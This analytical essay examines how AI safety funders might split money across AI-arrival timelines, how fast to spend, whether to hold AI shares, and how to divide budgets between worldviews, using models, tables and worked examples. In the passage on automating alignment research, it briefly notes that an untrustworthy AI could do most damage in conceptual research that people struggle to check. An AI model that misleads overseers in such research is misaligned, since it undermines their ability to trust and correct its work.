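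Suppose that every grant helps in only one scenario. Let *p* be the probability of a scenario, ℓ its leverage when every scenario has the same funding, and *x* the amount spent on it. The funder wants to make

$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\,\ln x_i$$

as large as possible without going over budget. An extra dollar for scenario *i* does *p*ᵢℓᵢ/*x*ᵢ of good. At the best split this has to be the same for every scenario, or the funder could gain by moving a dollar. Each scenario's share of the budget should therefore be proportional to its probability times its leverage:

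$$\frac{x_i}{B}=\frac{p_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j p_j\,\ell_j}$$

where *B* is the whole budget. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. One set of leverages favours early arrival, as Greenblatt does, and the other favours medium timelines, as Forethought does for money.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Leverage, favouring early arrival | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
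| Best share of the budget | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Leverage, favouring medium timelines | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Best share of the budget | 18% | 61% | 21% |

The two camps disagree about where money does the most good, but with the same forecast both would put more than half the budget into medium timelines. Changing the forecast shifts the budget more than this disagreement does. With probabilities of 45% for short timelines, 35% for medium and 20% for long, and the leverages that favour early arrival, the shares become 59%, 31% and 10%.

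Small mistakes do little harm in this model. If the leverages that favour early arrival are correct and the funder uses the other split, the loss is equivalent to wasting 5% of its budget. A funder that concentrated its money, with 80% in short timelines and 10% in each of the others, would lose the equivalent of nearly half its budget. So a large funder that has the leverages only roughly right needn't worry much about another few percentage points either way.

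A small donor is in a different position, because returns diminish with the whole field's spending and its own share of that is tiny. Suppose the best split for the field is 31/51/18 between short, medium and long timelines, and donors are spending 50/40/10. An extra dollar for long timelines would then do three times as much good as one for short timelines, so a donor with $2 million should give all of it to long timelines. However, nobody has good figures for the actual split. A large funder might also respond by moving its own money the other way, which would cancel the donor's effect.

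Cotton-Barratt collected estimates for a similar calculation, comparing AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the later problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on later arrival. But the individual estimates varied so widely that the product ranges from 0.12, using all the lowest, to 153, using all the highest.

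He also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost to a field today remains a 1% boost until AI arrives. In that model, work on later arrival was about 50% more valuable than work on early arrival. The contrast between the models suggests that grants for late arrival do best when they bring in more people and money, and that the case is weaker for a grant that only produces a result for 2045.

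### Grants that help in several scenarios

Most real grants would help at more than one date, which weakens the proportional rule considerably. At the best split, an extra dollar for a specialised grant does the same expected good, say 1 unit, in every scenario. If a general grant is half as effective as a specialised one in each of the three scenarios, an extra dollar for it does ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 units, more than for any specialised grant. In the illustration with leverages that favour early arrival, the funder should then put about 98% of its budget into the general grant.

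Greenblatt's claim that work for early arrival stays useful later has a similar effect. Suppose the forecast and the leverages stay the same. If an early grant does a fifth as much good in each later scenario as a specialised grant would, the best split moves from 31/51/18 to 51/41/8. If it does half as much, almost the whole budget should go to early grants. How useful a project remains across arrival dates can therefore matter more than the chance of early arrival, and funders have a better chance of learning about it, because they can check what became of old grants.

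A real budget should be less extreme than these results, because the calculation assumes the funder never runs out of good general grants and leaves out any value that long-term work keeps if AI comes early.

### Unfinished research that AI could take up

A half-finished line of research might keep some of that value if AI systems can continue it. According to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, people who want AI to do safety research will have to tell it what to study. A partly developed theory can serve as an instruction, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment. The benefit is largest for work that might take people decades to make practical, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals).

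One commenter on that post accepts the idea but guesses that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. Theory also takes time that could go to testing current models or to policy. A mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers, and theorists have a motive to believe that their unfinished work will matter.

In the $2 million choice, the doctoral programme did 10 units of good if AI came late and none if it came early. If the unfinished theses did a tenth as much good, or 1 unit, in the early case, the programme's value under forecast B would rise from 3.4 to 4.0, compared with 7.4 for the one-year test. To match the test, the unfinished theses would have to do almost 7 units of good, about two-thirds of what the finished programme does in the late case. Handing research to AI can recover part of a long project's value, but probably not enough to justify the project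 for someone who expects AI soon.

Another commenter on the post argues that theorists won't need company leaders to share computing power, because outsiders can use models nearly as good as the best as long as companies sell access. That access could end if the models became too useful to hackers. If progress sped up sharply, a model 90 days behind the best might also be far worse.

Checking the work is a harder problem. *Takes on automating alignment* describes an automated researcher from Anthropic that beat people at an alignment task with a clear score to improve, although it may have won only because it could run more experiments. Theoretical work rarely has such a score. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people are fairly good at evaluating ordinary experimental science but much worse at evaluating conceptual research, which they can often assess only by thinking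 about it. An untrustworthy AI could therefore do the most damage in the research where its help is most needed. Mathematics is a partial exception, because people or computers can check a proof, and AI has already settled famous questions such as Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry. But a correct proof improves safety only if it proves the right theorem.

How soon AI can speed up a research agenda also depends on whether the work can be split into short tasks. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* uses the AI Futures Project's model of progress, in which AI can replace an AI company's programmers once it can handle projects that would take a person 130 years. If the same threshold applies to alignment researchers, the model implies that AI could replace them in about 2031. AI could speed up an agenda much earlier if researchers can split it into tasks that take a person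 a couple of hours.

A funder of long-term theory can improve its odds of success by first paying researchers to write down the problem, explain how anyone would recognise a correct solution, and list the smaller questions that lead to it. A theorist could write a first version in a few months, and it would be useful to the next doctoral student even if advanced AI did not arrive until 2047. The funder could also put off projects that mainly need a lot of programming, which AI will soon do more cheaply.

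## Calculating how fast to spend from a forecast

Money that a funder holds back can earn a return. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, argues that donors who care about the distant future should consider investing for decades or even centuries before they give, an approach supporters call patient philanthropy. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), he pointed out that American shares had returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate money doubles about every ten years and grows a thousandfold in a hundred. Later donors will also know more. For example, nobody in 1820 could have paid for malaria nets. And it would be quite a coincidence if today were the best moment in history to give.

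Whether to wait depends on the funder's discount rate, which is how much less it values good done a year later. Most people prefer good things sooner, but Trammell's patient funder discounts the future only for practical risks, such as theft or trustees who abandon the founder's aims. Other donors' impatience can strengthen the case for waiting. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who fund the same cause but have different discount rates. In the simplest versions, the patient donor spends nothing at first, because the others are already spending faster than it would like, and the impatient donors spend nothing later.

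A deadline changes this, because money saved past it may be worthless. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming within about a decade, donors have an important but brief chance to spend and should take it. If it is further off, he finds it unclear whether they should spend or save, partly because AI could raise investment returns and make long-lived institutions more reliable.

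In a simple model, the good done each year rises with the logarithm of that year's spending, and money does nothing once AI has arrived. The best share of capital to spend each year is the discount rate plus the yearly chance that AI arrives, regardless of investment returns. A funder with a 1% discount rate would spend 1% a year if AI were never going to arrive. If AI has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year, which puts the median about ten years away, the funder would spend 8% a year.

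The best starting rate for forecasts of other shapes, ignoring the 1%, is one divided by the average number of years until arrival. The invented forecast with a median of ten years has an average of 16.5 years because of its long tail of late dates, so the best starting rate is about 6%.

### A two-period example

Safety research lasts, so a funder may care less about each year's output than about the total in hand when AI arrives. This can make the best pace far more sensitive to the forecast. Take a funder with 1 unit of money and two chances to spend it. Savings grow by 50% between the two. AI arrives before the second chance with probability *q*, and the chance of success is proportional to the square root of all the research bought by the time AI arrives. If the funder spends *x* at first, and the rest if the second chance comes, it wants to maximise

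$$q\sqrt{x}+(1-q)\sqrt{x+1.5(1-x)}$$

| Chance that AI arrives first (*q*) | Best first-period spend | Loss from spending a third instead | Loss from spending everything instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 33% | none | 4% |
| 30% | 81% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 13% | none |

Raising the chance of early arrival from 20% to 30% raises the best first-period spending from a third of the money to four-fifths. This is because research bought early still counts if AI comes late, so spending a unit now gives up only the half unit of growth it would have earned. The funder should spend everything once the odds of early arrival, *q*/(1−*q*), reach the growth rate on its savings. Here that rate is 50%, so the threshold is *q* = 1/3.

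Below that point, the best ratio of early research to late research is

$$\frac{x}{1.5-0.5x}=\left(\frac{2q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

The square magnifies any change in the odds. It comes from the square root in the success formula, and the answer changes less sharply under other assumptions about diminishing returns. If success rose with the logarithm of research, for example, the best first-period spend would be 3*q*, or 60% at *q* = 20% and 90% at *q* = 30%.

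The last two columns of the table show much smaller effects. A funder who believes *q* is 20% when it is really 30% spends less than half of what it should, but loses only about 2% of the achievable good. Larger mistakes lead to larger losses. A funder who considers 20% and 50% equally likely should use the average, 35%, because the value of each plan is a linear function of *q*. At 35%, it should spend everything.

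### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much fuller version of this calculation. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. The funder's capital *M* earns a return *r* and falls with spending on research, *x*ᴿ, and on influence, *x*ᴵ (a dot means change per year):

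$$\dot M=rM-x_R-x_I$$

Cook and Corlouer start *r* at 20% a year, based on how fast the wealth of the effective altruism movement had grown, and let it drift down to 8.5%. Spending adds to a stock of research, *R*, and a stock of influence, *I*. With their best guesses for the inputs, these change by

$$\dot R=x_R^{0.3}-0.03R,\qquad \dot I=c(t)\,x_I^{0.2}\,I^{0.3}-0.25I$$

The exponents on spending determine how fast returns diminish. Doubling a year's research budget adds 23% to that year's new research, and doubling the influence budget adds 15% to that year's new influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as methods go out of date, while influence loses 25% because a company that listens today may not be the one that builds AGI. The factor *c*(*t*) shrinks as more groups compete to influence the same developers.

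The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, *S*, in which research can partly make up for a lack of influence. The chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

Extra preparedness does little at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle and little at the top. The constants *l* and *S*₀ describe how hard the problem is. The last step averages the chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with a discount *d* of 2% a year for other catastrophes:

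$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

A computer then searches for the spending schedule that makes *U* as large as possible. The table shows the best average rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year. The figures in brackets are the gains over spending 2% on research and 2% on influence every year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

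| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (gain 38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5–6.5% (2%) |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or later. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder at the flat bottom of the curve can save until it is rich enough to reach the steep part if it has decades, but not if it has only eight years.

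The highest spending rate brings one of the smaller gains. In the hard case with a 2030 median, spending 35% a year instead of 4% raises the chance of success by a relative 12%, for example from 10% to about 11%. Timing matters less in this case because money makes little difference to the outcome.

These high rates depend heavily on the assumed growth in capital. A funder whose capital grows 20% a year can spend 20% a year without reducing its capital. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule usually did only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's growth. When they assumed slower growth, the best rate fell but stayed above the 3% or less that they thought donors were spending at the time.

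Cook chose the model's roughly forty inputs himself, and says he spent at least five minutes on each, sometimes no more. A month after publication, he added a simulation that drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. In that simulation, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but its results are probably a better guide than the 35% figure for a funder with no firm view on the inputs.

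An alternative version of the model separates assets that grow, such as skills and trust, from work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety methods to current systems. With a median forecast of 2040 or 2050, the funder should spend no more than about 3% of its assets a year on the short-lived work, compared with 5–10% for a median of 2030. So a funder can have a high overall spending rate without spending heavily on tests of today's models.

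### Keeping a reserve for a late warning

A funder might learn that AGI is close while there is still time to spend. Cook and Corlouer call this a fire alarm. In their example, the leading company has built AGI but is holding it back as unsafe, and they guess that a less careful rival is six months behind. Being able to spend 10% of the funder's remaining money in those six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, the increase was 56%.

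These two figures deserve little weight, because they depend on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer raise research spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. A number above 1 is smaller when raised to the power 0.05 than to the power 0.3, and a number below 1 is larger. The same budget can therefore buy relatively less research after the warning if the funder counts in millions, and relatively more if it counts in billions. (The rates in the table assume no warning, so this doesn't affect them.)

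The possibility of a warning also raised the best spending rate before the warning, whereas in the two-period example it lowers it. If the funder could still use a fifth of its savings when AI came early, its best first-period spend at *q* = 30% would fall from 81% to 49%, because saving would be less risky. The results probably differ partly because last-minute spending in the fuller model works better when the funder has already built up research and influence. Doubling either stock beforehand makes each last-minute dollar 23% more effective.

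That assumption seems reasonable. A reserve is of little use to a funder that knows no one who could do the work. A funder with $100 million that holds back $10 million for a warning would have to approve grants for all $10 million within months, possibly during a panic. It would need to decide in advance what counts as a warning, who can release the money and which groups would receive it. The best candidates are groups it already funds. A funder could also empty its reserve on a false alarm, which Cook and Corlouer don't model.

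### Why an earlier model gave lower rates

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached much lower spending rates. Its model also has one funder for the whole field, who decides once a decade how much to spend on research. The funder doesn't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before the research is finished. Otherwise, the AGI is friendly and the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things.

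The best spending rate depends on the median forecast for AGI, but it never goes above 5% a year. If the median is 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. If the median is only ten years away, the rate is 5% for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two models value money left over after AGI. Cook and Corlouer's model gives it no value. In the earlier model, the final payoff is the logarithm of the money left, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the funder should never spend everything. An older draft of that model also gave leftover money no value. Its best spending rates were far higher, and in some conditions the funder spent the whole budget at once. According to the post, the payoff was changed because a model in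 which safety research is the only thing worth buying will obviously favour buying a lot of it.

Cook and Corlouer's assumption suits money already set aside for AI safety, while the earlier model's suits a fortune with other uses. Disagreements about the right spending rate sometimes arise only because people are calculating it from different totals. For example, a donor who sets aside a quarter of its wealth for AI safety and spends that quarter at 20% a year spends 5% of its whole fortune on the problem in the first year.

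### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer assumed that donors had about $4 billion for AI safety, based on roughly 15% of fortunes worth $32.3 billion in total. More than half of that wealth, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost it when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published.

The field has since become much richer. In the model, multiplying the starting money by ten raised the measure of success from 0.32 to 0.67, and dividing it by ten lowered the measure to 0.09. Cook and Corlouer found that the richer of these two funders should spend at a much higher rate, because it can move directly to the steep part of the curve. If the other inputs were unchanged, the new money would therefore be a reason to spend a larger share of capital, as well as more dollars.

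The share donors spend now is hard to estimate because the total available is uncertain. Manifund's estimate of $1.85 billion for 2026 would be 46% of the $4 billion in the model, 10% of $18.5 billion, or 5% of $37 billion. The larger totals are not absurd, since a tenth of the Anthropic founders' pledges would add about $11 billion if it went to AI safety.

Newer donors may be slow to start, though. *The third wave of American philanthropy*, a May 2026 post by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, reports that donor-advised funds pay out 20–25% a year on average. Ransohoff assumes a 10% payout rate for AI wealth, which gives $37 billion a year across all causes. Fortune (2026) gives a less hopeful account of the newly rich, reporting that many find the choice of charities overwhelming. A donor-advised fund lets them take the tax deduction immediately and choose a charity later.

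One limit of the model has become more serious as the field has grown. Its diminishing returns are fixed, so a sudden rise in spending works as well as a gradual one. With its exponent of 0.3, the jump from about $570 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026 would produce about 42% more research a year. In practice, the gain depends on having enough grantmakers and research managers to use the money, and a funder that has spent two years training them will get more from the same budget. This is a reason to start early and raise spending steadily.

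The model's other limit, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, is that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, such as safety work by AI companies, universities and governments. A funder can roughly account for this research by using a higher discount rate, since someone else may solve the problem first. The higher rate favors spending sooner. But if outsiders do most of the work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The same weakness affects a donor with $2 million, who can't set the pace for the field. That donor should give everything this year if large funders are spending too slowly, and save if they are spending too fast.

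### Saving for an intelligence explosion

A new version of the argument for patience, based on short AI timelines, appeared in 2026. In Forethought's July podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss research still in progress. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress once AI does most AI research. They think a donor who expects one could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times its money by investing, and that markets haven't priced this in. They also don't think AGI is a deadline for spending, because a donor could still hire AI workers during the explosion.

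In the two-period example, the best first-period spend depends heavily on the returns. If savings grow tenfold between the periods instead of by half, it drops from 81% to 2% at *q* = 30%. Even at *q* = 50% it is only 11%, so expecting returns that large is almost enough on its own to justify saving most of the money.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied in August. Manifund had seen a draft in which MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund proposed 30–50% instead. Spread evenly over that period, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to about 9–15%. MacAskill's rate is below every rate in Cook and Corlouer's table, and Manifund's is close to the table's rates for a 2040 median.

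Manifund's main objection is that other donors hold AI shares too. A donor that gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If it waits for a tenfold return, other donors' shares will also have grown tenfold, and its $10 billion could be 1% of $1 trillion in annual funding. If a donor's fraction of total funding is what matters, the extra growth is no reason to wait.

The objection is good, but comparing those two numbers overstates it. The "half" seems to refer to a narrow field such as AI safety, while the trillion seems to cover giving to every cause. If a twentieth of that trillion went to AI safety, the donor's $10 billion would still be a fifth of the field's funding. That is a smaller share than before, and MacAskill could reply that each dollar would buy far more work by then. That seems hard to settle in advance.

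Manifund's other reasons depend less on guesses about share prices. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust. Donors also need practice, and they learn from the results of early grants which later ones to make. Some opportunities are tied to fixed dates, such as the 2028 American election. Manifund also suggests its own programme as one place to put $100 million. MacAskill accepts part of this argument and thinks the best option will often be to spend now on making later giving faster and better. Forethought adds that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

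The two sides also want different things from the money. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks MacAskill is more patient because he believes some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others. It may be easier to see how to influence those futures once the explosion has begun. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same discussion, expects that by then people will either have lost already or have plenty of money for the problem. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has much less reason to wait.

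Even during an explosion, early spending may be better than late spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research over 18 months of very fast progress. The danger builds up throughout, so safety knowledge gained early protects for longer. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, the danger comes all at once, and the model doesn't count the protection that early research gives along the way.

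Gan's numbers depend on an assumed scenario, and a donor faces a different tradeoff. The company gives up some service to its customers, while a donor who spends early gives up investment growth. Still, the numbers are some evidence that a donor who saves for the explosion should have its grants ready before it starts.

### Holding or selling AI shares

A funder that keeps some money back must also decide what to hold it in. For many AI safety donors the default is shares in AI companies, because those shares are the source of their wealth. In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Pollard reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion at its share sale in November. The value of pledges made as a percentage of founders' shares therefore grew roughly fourfold in nine months,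 or a little less after allowing for newly issued shares. The value could fall just as quickly. If a funder spends a fixed percentage of these holdings each year, its grants will rise and fall with the share price, and charities can't hire and dismiss staff that quickly.

There is still a respectable argument for holding AI shares. They should rise most if AI advances fast, and a donor who thinks money does more good in that case will want to have more of it then. Investors call this mission hedging. As an invented example, suppose AI shares triple if progress is fast and lose 70% if it is slow, each with an even chance, while a broad mix of investments grows 20% either way. Suppose also that the good done rises with the logarithm of the money available. If a given amount of money does equal good in both cases, the funder should hold a third of the fund in AI shares. If it does twice as much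 good in the fast case, the funder should hold two-thirds, and if it does half as much, none.

That calculation treats the funder as the only donor. Suppose instead that everyone else in the field holds only AI shares. If progress is slow, the whole field will be short of money, and a small donor who still has some can do a lot of good with it. With the same invented returns, the small donor should buy AI shares only if funding does more than five times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one. The real field's holdings are less extreme, but enough of them are in AI companies that most small donors should probably hold few AI shares or none. A donor who shares MacAskill's hope of enormous returns could still reach a different answer.

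Even donors who want to stay invested in AI should sell enough to cover the grants they have already promised. They should also keep their reserve for a late warning in cash or bonds, since a warning might come when share prices are falling or when they aren't allowed to sell. Anthropic employees who can't sell yet can still avoid promising a charity three years of salaries based on one day's share price.

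## Dividing money between worldviews

A funder has to decide how large the AI safety fund should be before setting a spending schedule. A donor who also cares about malaria or farm animals can't decide that from a forecast of when AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving uses worldview diversification, which means giving each of several plausible worldviews a share of the money.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder and former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, set out the policy of dividing money between worldviews when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he uses "worldview" to include beliefs about method, such as how far to trust an explicit calculation. By 2018 he was working with three worldviews, each with a different standard for judging grants: their effect on civilisation's long-term future, how much they helped people in the next few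 decades, and how much they helped people and animals over the same period. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. AI safety comes mainly under catastrophic risk.

### Why not back the best guess?

Karnofsky's case against his own policy of dividing money between worldviews starts by comparing malaria charities with campaigns against cages for hens. In 2016 a good malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns did the equivalent of adding a year of hen life for about a cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and none if hens don't count. The two causes do equal good per dollar only if a hen's year counts for almost exactly a ten-thousandth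 of a person's, which would be quite a coincidence. On this argument, one worldview is probably far better than the rest, and a funder who wants to do the most good should put all its money behind its best guess.

His main reply is that returns diminish. He guesses that ten times the money in a field like AI safety would do only about twice the good. He then imagines ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any other. Putting the whole budget into the best one then does 10 units, and splitting it equally does 14. If the same curve holds at every scale, the ideal split gives the best worldview 53% and the others about 5% each, which does 15.7 units.

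That argument fails if one worldview is vastly better than the others. If the best were 100 times as good, it should get about 99% of the money. Karnofsky accepts this, but says he thinks of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value", for reasons he finds hard to model. The chicken example makes that harder to believe.

His other reasons are partly practical. A funder with staff and contacts in several fields can expand quickly if it changes its mind, apply lessons from one field to another, and advise donors with different values. AI safety is an example of the first benefit. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. They had been funding it since 2015, so there was already a programme to expand when he changed his mind.

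Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the fortune must fund each person's favourite cause up to the point where returns fall sharply. On his curve, a tenth of the money does half the good, so the rich person gives up at most about half of the good they could have done by their own standards. The others gain far more than they would if the rich person ignored their causes.

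Little of this applies to small donors. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversifying even to someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient thinks smaller donors can sensibly stick to one area.

### Values without a common unit

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the money into "buckets", one for each worldview, each with its own standard for grants. The alternative was to score every grant on a single scale, but the result can then depend on the unit used.

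Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts 1% as much as a person and that it doesn't count at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, and chickens are so cheap to help that most of the money goes to them. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The average is also astronomical, so all the money goes to people. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations. Karnofsky finds the first more natural but knows of no clear principle for choosing it.

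Coefficient now considers this the most compelling reason to diversify. It divides money among worldviews mostly according to how credible it finds each one overall, and admits that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It also admits that many philosophers would dispute the premise.

### How the split reaches an AI budget

The clearest example dates from January 2023, after FTX had collapsed and Open Philanthropy needed a new standard for grants meant to protect the long-term future, including AI safety. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, assumed that 30–50% of the organisation's money would go to this work and be spent over 20 to 50 years. He and his colleagues ranked the previous 18 months of grants and judged how far down the list they could afford to fund. About 55% of those grants, by value, would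 have met the new standard.

With a 5% return after inflation, spending a fund over 20 years means using about 8% of the starting capital each year, and spending it over 50 years means using about 5.5%. For every $1 billion the donors had, the worldview's yearly budget could be anything from $16.5 million to $40 million. Uncertainty about the worldview's share changes that budget by a factor of 1.7, and uncertainty about the pace of spending changes it by a factor of less than 1.5. Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate the value of each grant directly, but he had seen several attempts and didn't trust any of them enough to follow it.

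Actual spending did not always match the planned shares. In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its money for work on the long-term future. Through 2022 the actual share was about 30%, mostly because there were too few good grants to make, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

Later increases came largely from new facts. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy said it aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. The loss of FTX had cut the money it expected from other donors by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that 1% less money in a field makes the next dollar there about 1% more valuable, so on that assumption the next dollar had become more than twice as valuable. Its spending on AI safety, security and building up the field then grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025,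 and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes the latest rise to shorter timelines and the prospect of new donors, who will need larger organisations to fund.

A forecast that AI will arrive early can also strengthen the case for AI safety under other worldviews. Karnofsky noted in 2018 that a big enough catastrophic risk is worth reducing for the sake of people alive today. If AI arrives in 2030, nearly all of those people will still be alive and exposed to the risk.

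### Early and late arrival

Coefficient also divides some of its effort within AI safety. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams, organised by topic, hedge across possible arrival dates. This looks like worldview diversification on a smaller scale, where the two worldviews are that transformative AI will arrive soon and that it will arrive late.

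People who expect AI in 2029 and people who expect it in 2047 mostly want the same thing, so it is a bit misleading to compare their forecasts to worldviews. Both groups can measure a grant in the same unit, which is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Karnofsky made a similar distinction in 2018, when he wrote that ordinary expected value would be the right way to handle doubt about animals if the only question were whether they are conscious.

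In the $2 million choice, the doctoral programme won under forecast A and the one-year test won under forecast B. If a funder gives the two forecasts equal weight, the test averages 6.1 and the doctoral programme about 5.1, so the funder should choose the test. It should choose the doctoral programme only if it puts more than 68% of the weight on forecast A.

Coefficient Giving has handled a factual dispute in much this way. Its researchers and those at GiveWell, which recommends evidence-backed health charities, scored samples of each other's grants. Coefficient's staff rated Coefficient's grants about three times as highly as GiveWell's staff did. Coefficient gave the two teams' views equal weight, rather than giving each team half the money, and raised an adjustment in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

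The best reply is that some factual disputes won't be settled before the money has to be spent, and that this one may partly be about method. One forecaster trusts trends in AI performance, while another distrusts any argument that predicts an unprecedented event. Karnofsky made a similar point about the long-term future. A funder can't fairly judge an objection to speculative calculations by putting it into one.

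This is a fair point, but it matters less for dates than for the long-term future. There, the possible value of trillions of future lives can swamp everything else in the sum, however sceptical the funder is. For dates, the estimates of leverage usually differ by factors of two or three, so averaging the forecasts doesn't hand the whole budget to one side. A funder can also put 50% on each forecast without expecting anyone to settle the dispute. (If it refuses to put any weights on them, it needs another kind of rule, such as choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.)

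Whether funders split the money or average the forecasts may not matter much. Under the earlier logarithmic rule, with the leverages that favour early arrival, giving half the money to believers in each forecast puts 55% into short timelines, 32% into medium and 13% into long. Averaging the forecasts first gives 57%, 31% and 12%.

Separate budgets do more harm to general grants, which help across several possible arrival dates. If a general grant does 60% as much good in each scenario as the best grant specialised for it, staff who fund only for early arrival and staff who fund only for late arrival will both turn it down, even when it is the best choice for the fund as a whole. A separate short-timelines team still makes sense for building skill and acting quickly, but someone needs to look for the grants that neither side would choose.

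### Two budgets, two exchange rates

Separate budgets can waste money in another way, even when the worldviews differ about values. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder who gives each cause a fixed sum every year. Suppose one budget is for AI safety and the other for global health, and each has its own unit of good. The table shows how many units $1 million buys. The year 1 numbers are Sempere's, and the year 2 numbers are invented.

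| | Weakest AI grant funded | Best AI grant rejected | Weakest health grant funded | Best health grant rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

In year 1 the funder buys 3 health units when it could have bought 5 AI units, so it acts as if an AI unit is worth at most 0.6 health units. In year 2 it buys 4 AI units when it could have bought 6 health units, so it acts as if an AI unit is worth at least 1.5 health units.

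Suppose a funder moves $1 million from health to AI in year 1 and moves $1 million back in year 2. Health loses 3 units and then gains 6, while AI gains 5 and then loses 4. Overall, health gains 3 units and AI gains 1, without any extra spending. The funder can tell that this is an improvement without deciding how much an AI unit is worth.

The trade is really a loan, so staff can get the same result without trading if each budget has its own capital instead of a yearly allowance. The health staff can save $1 million in year 1, and the AI staff can spend $1 million early. Karnofsky's 2018 plan worked roughly like this, since staff would compare each grant with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the same bucket, now or later. Sempere quotes that part of the plan as a sign that Open Philanthropy had the problem, but in this example it seems to solve it. The solution works only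 if staff foresee that next year will be different and have capital left to bring forward.

### Trading, bargaining and redrawing the lines

Sempere's suggestions include letting the people who run each budget trade and having them agree on a fixed exchange rate. He worries that the rate would depend on who was the better or more stubborn negotiator.

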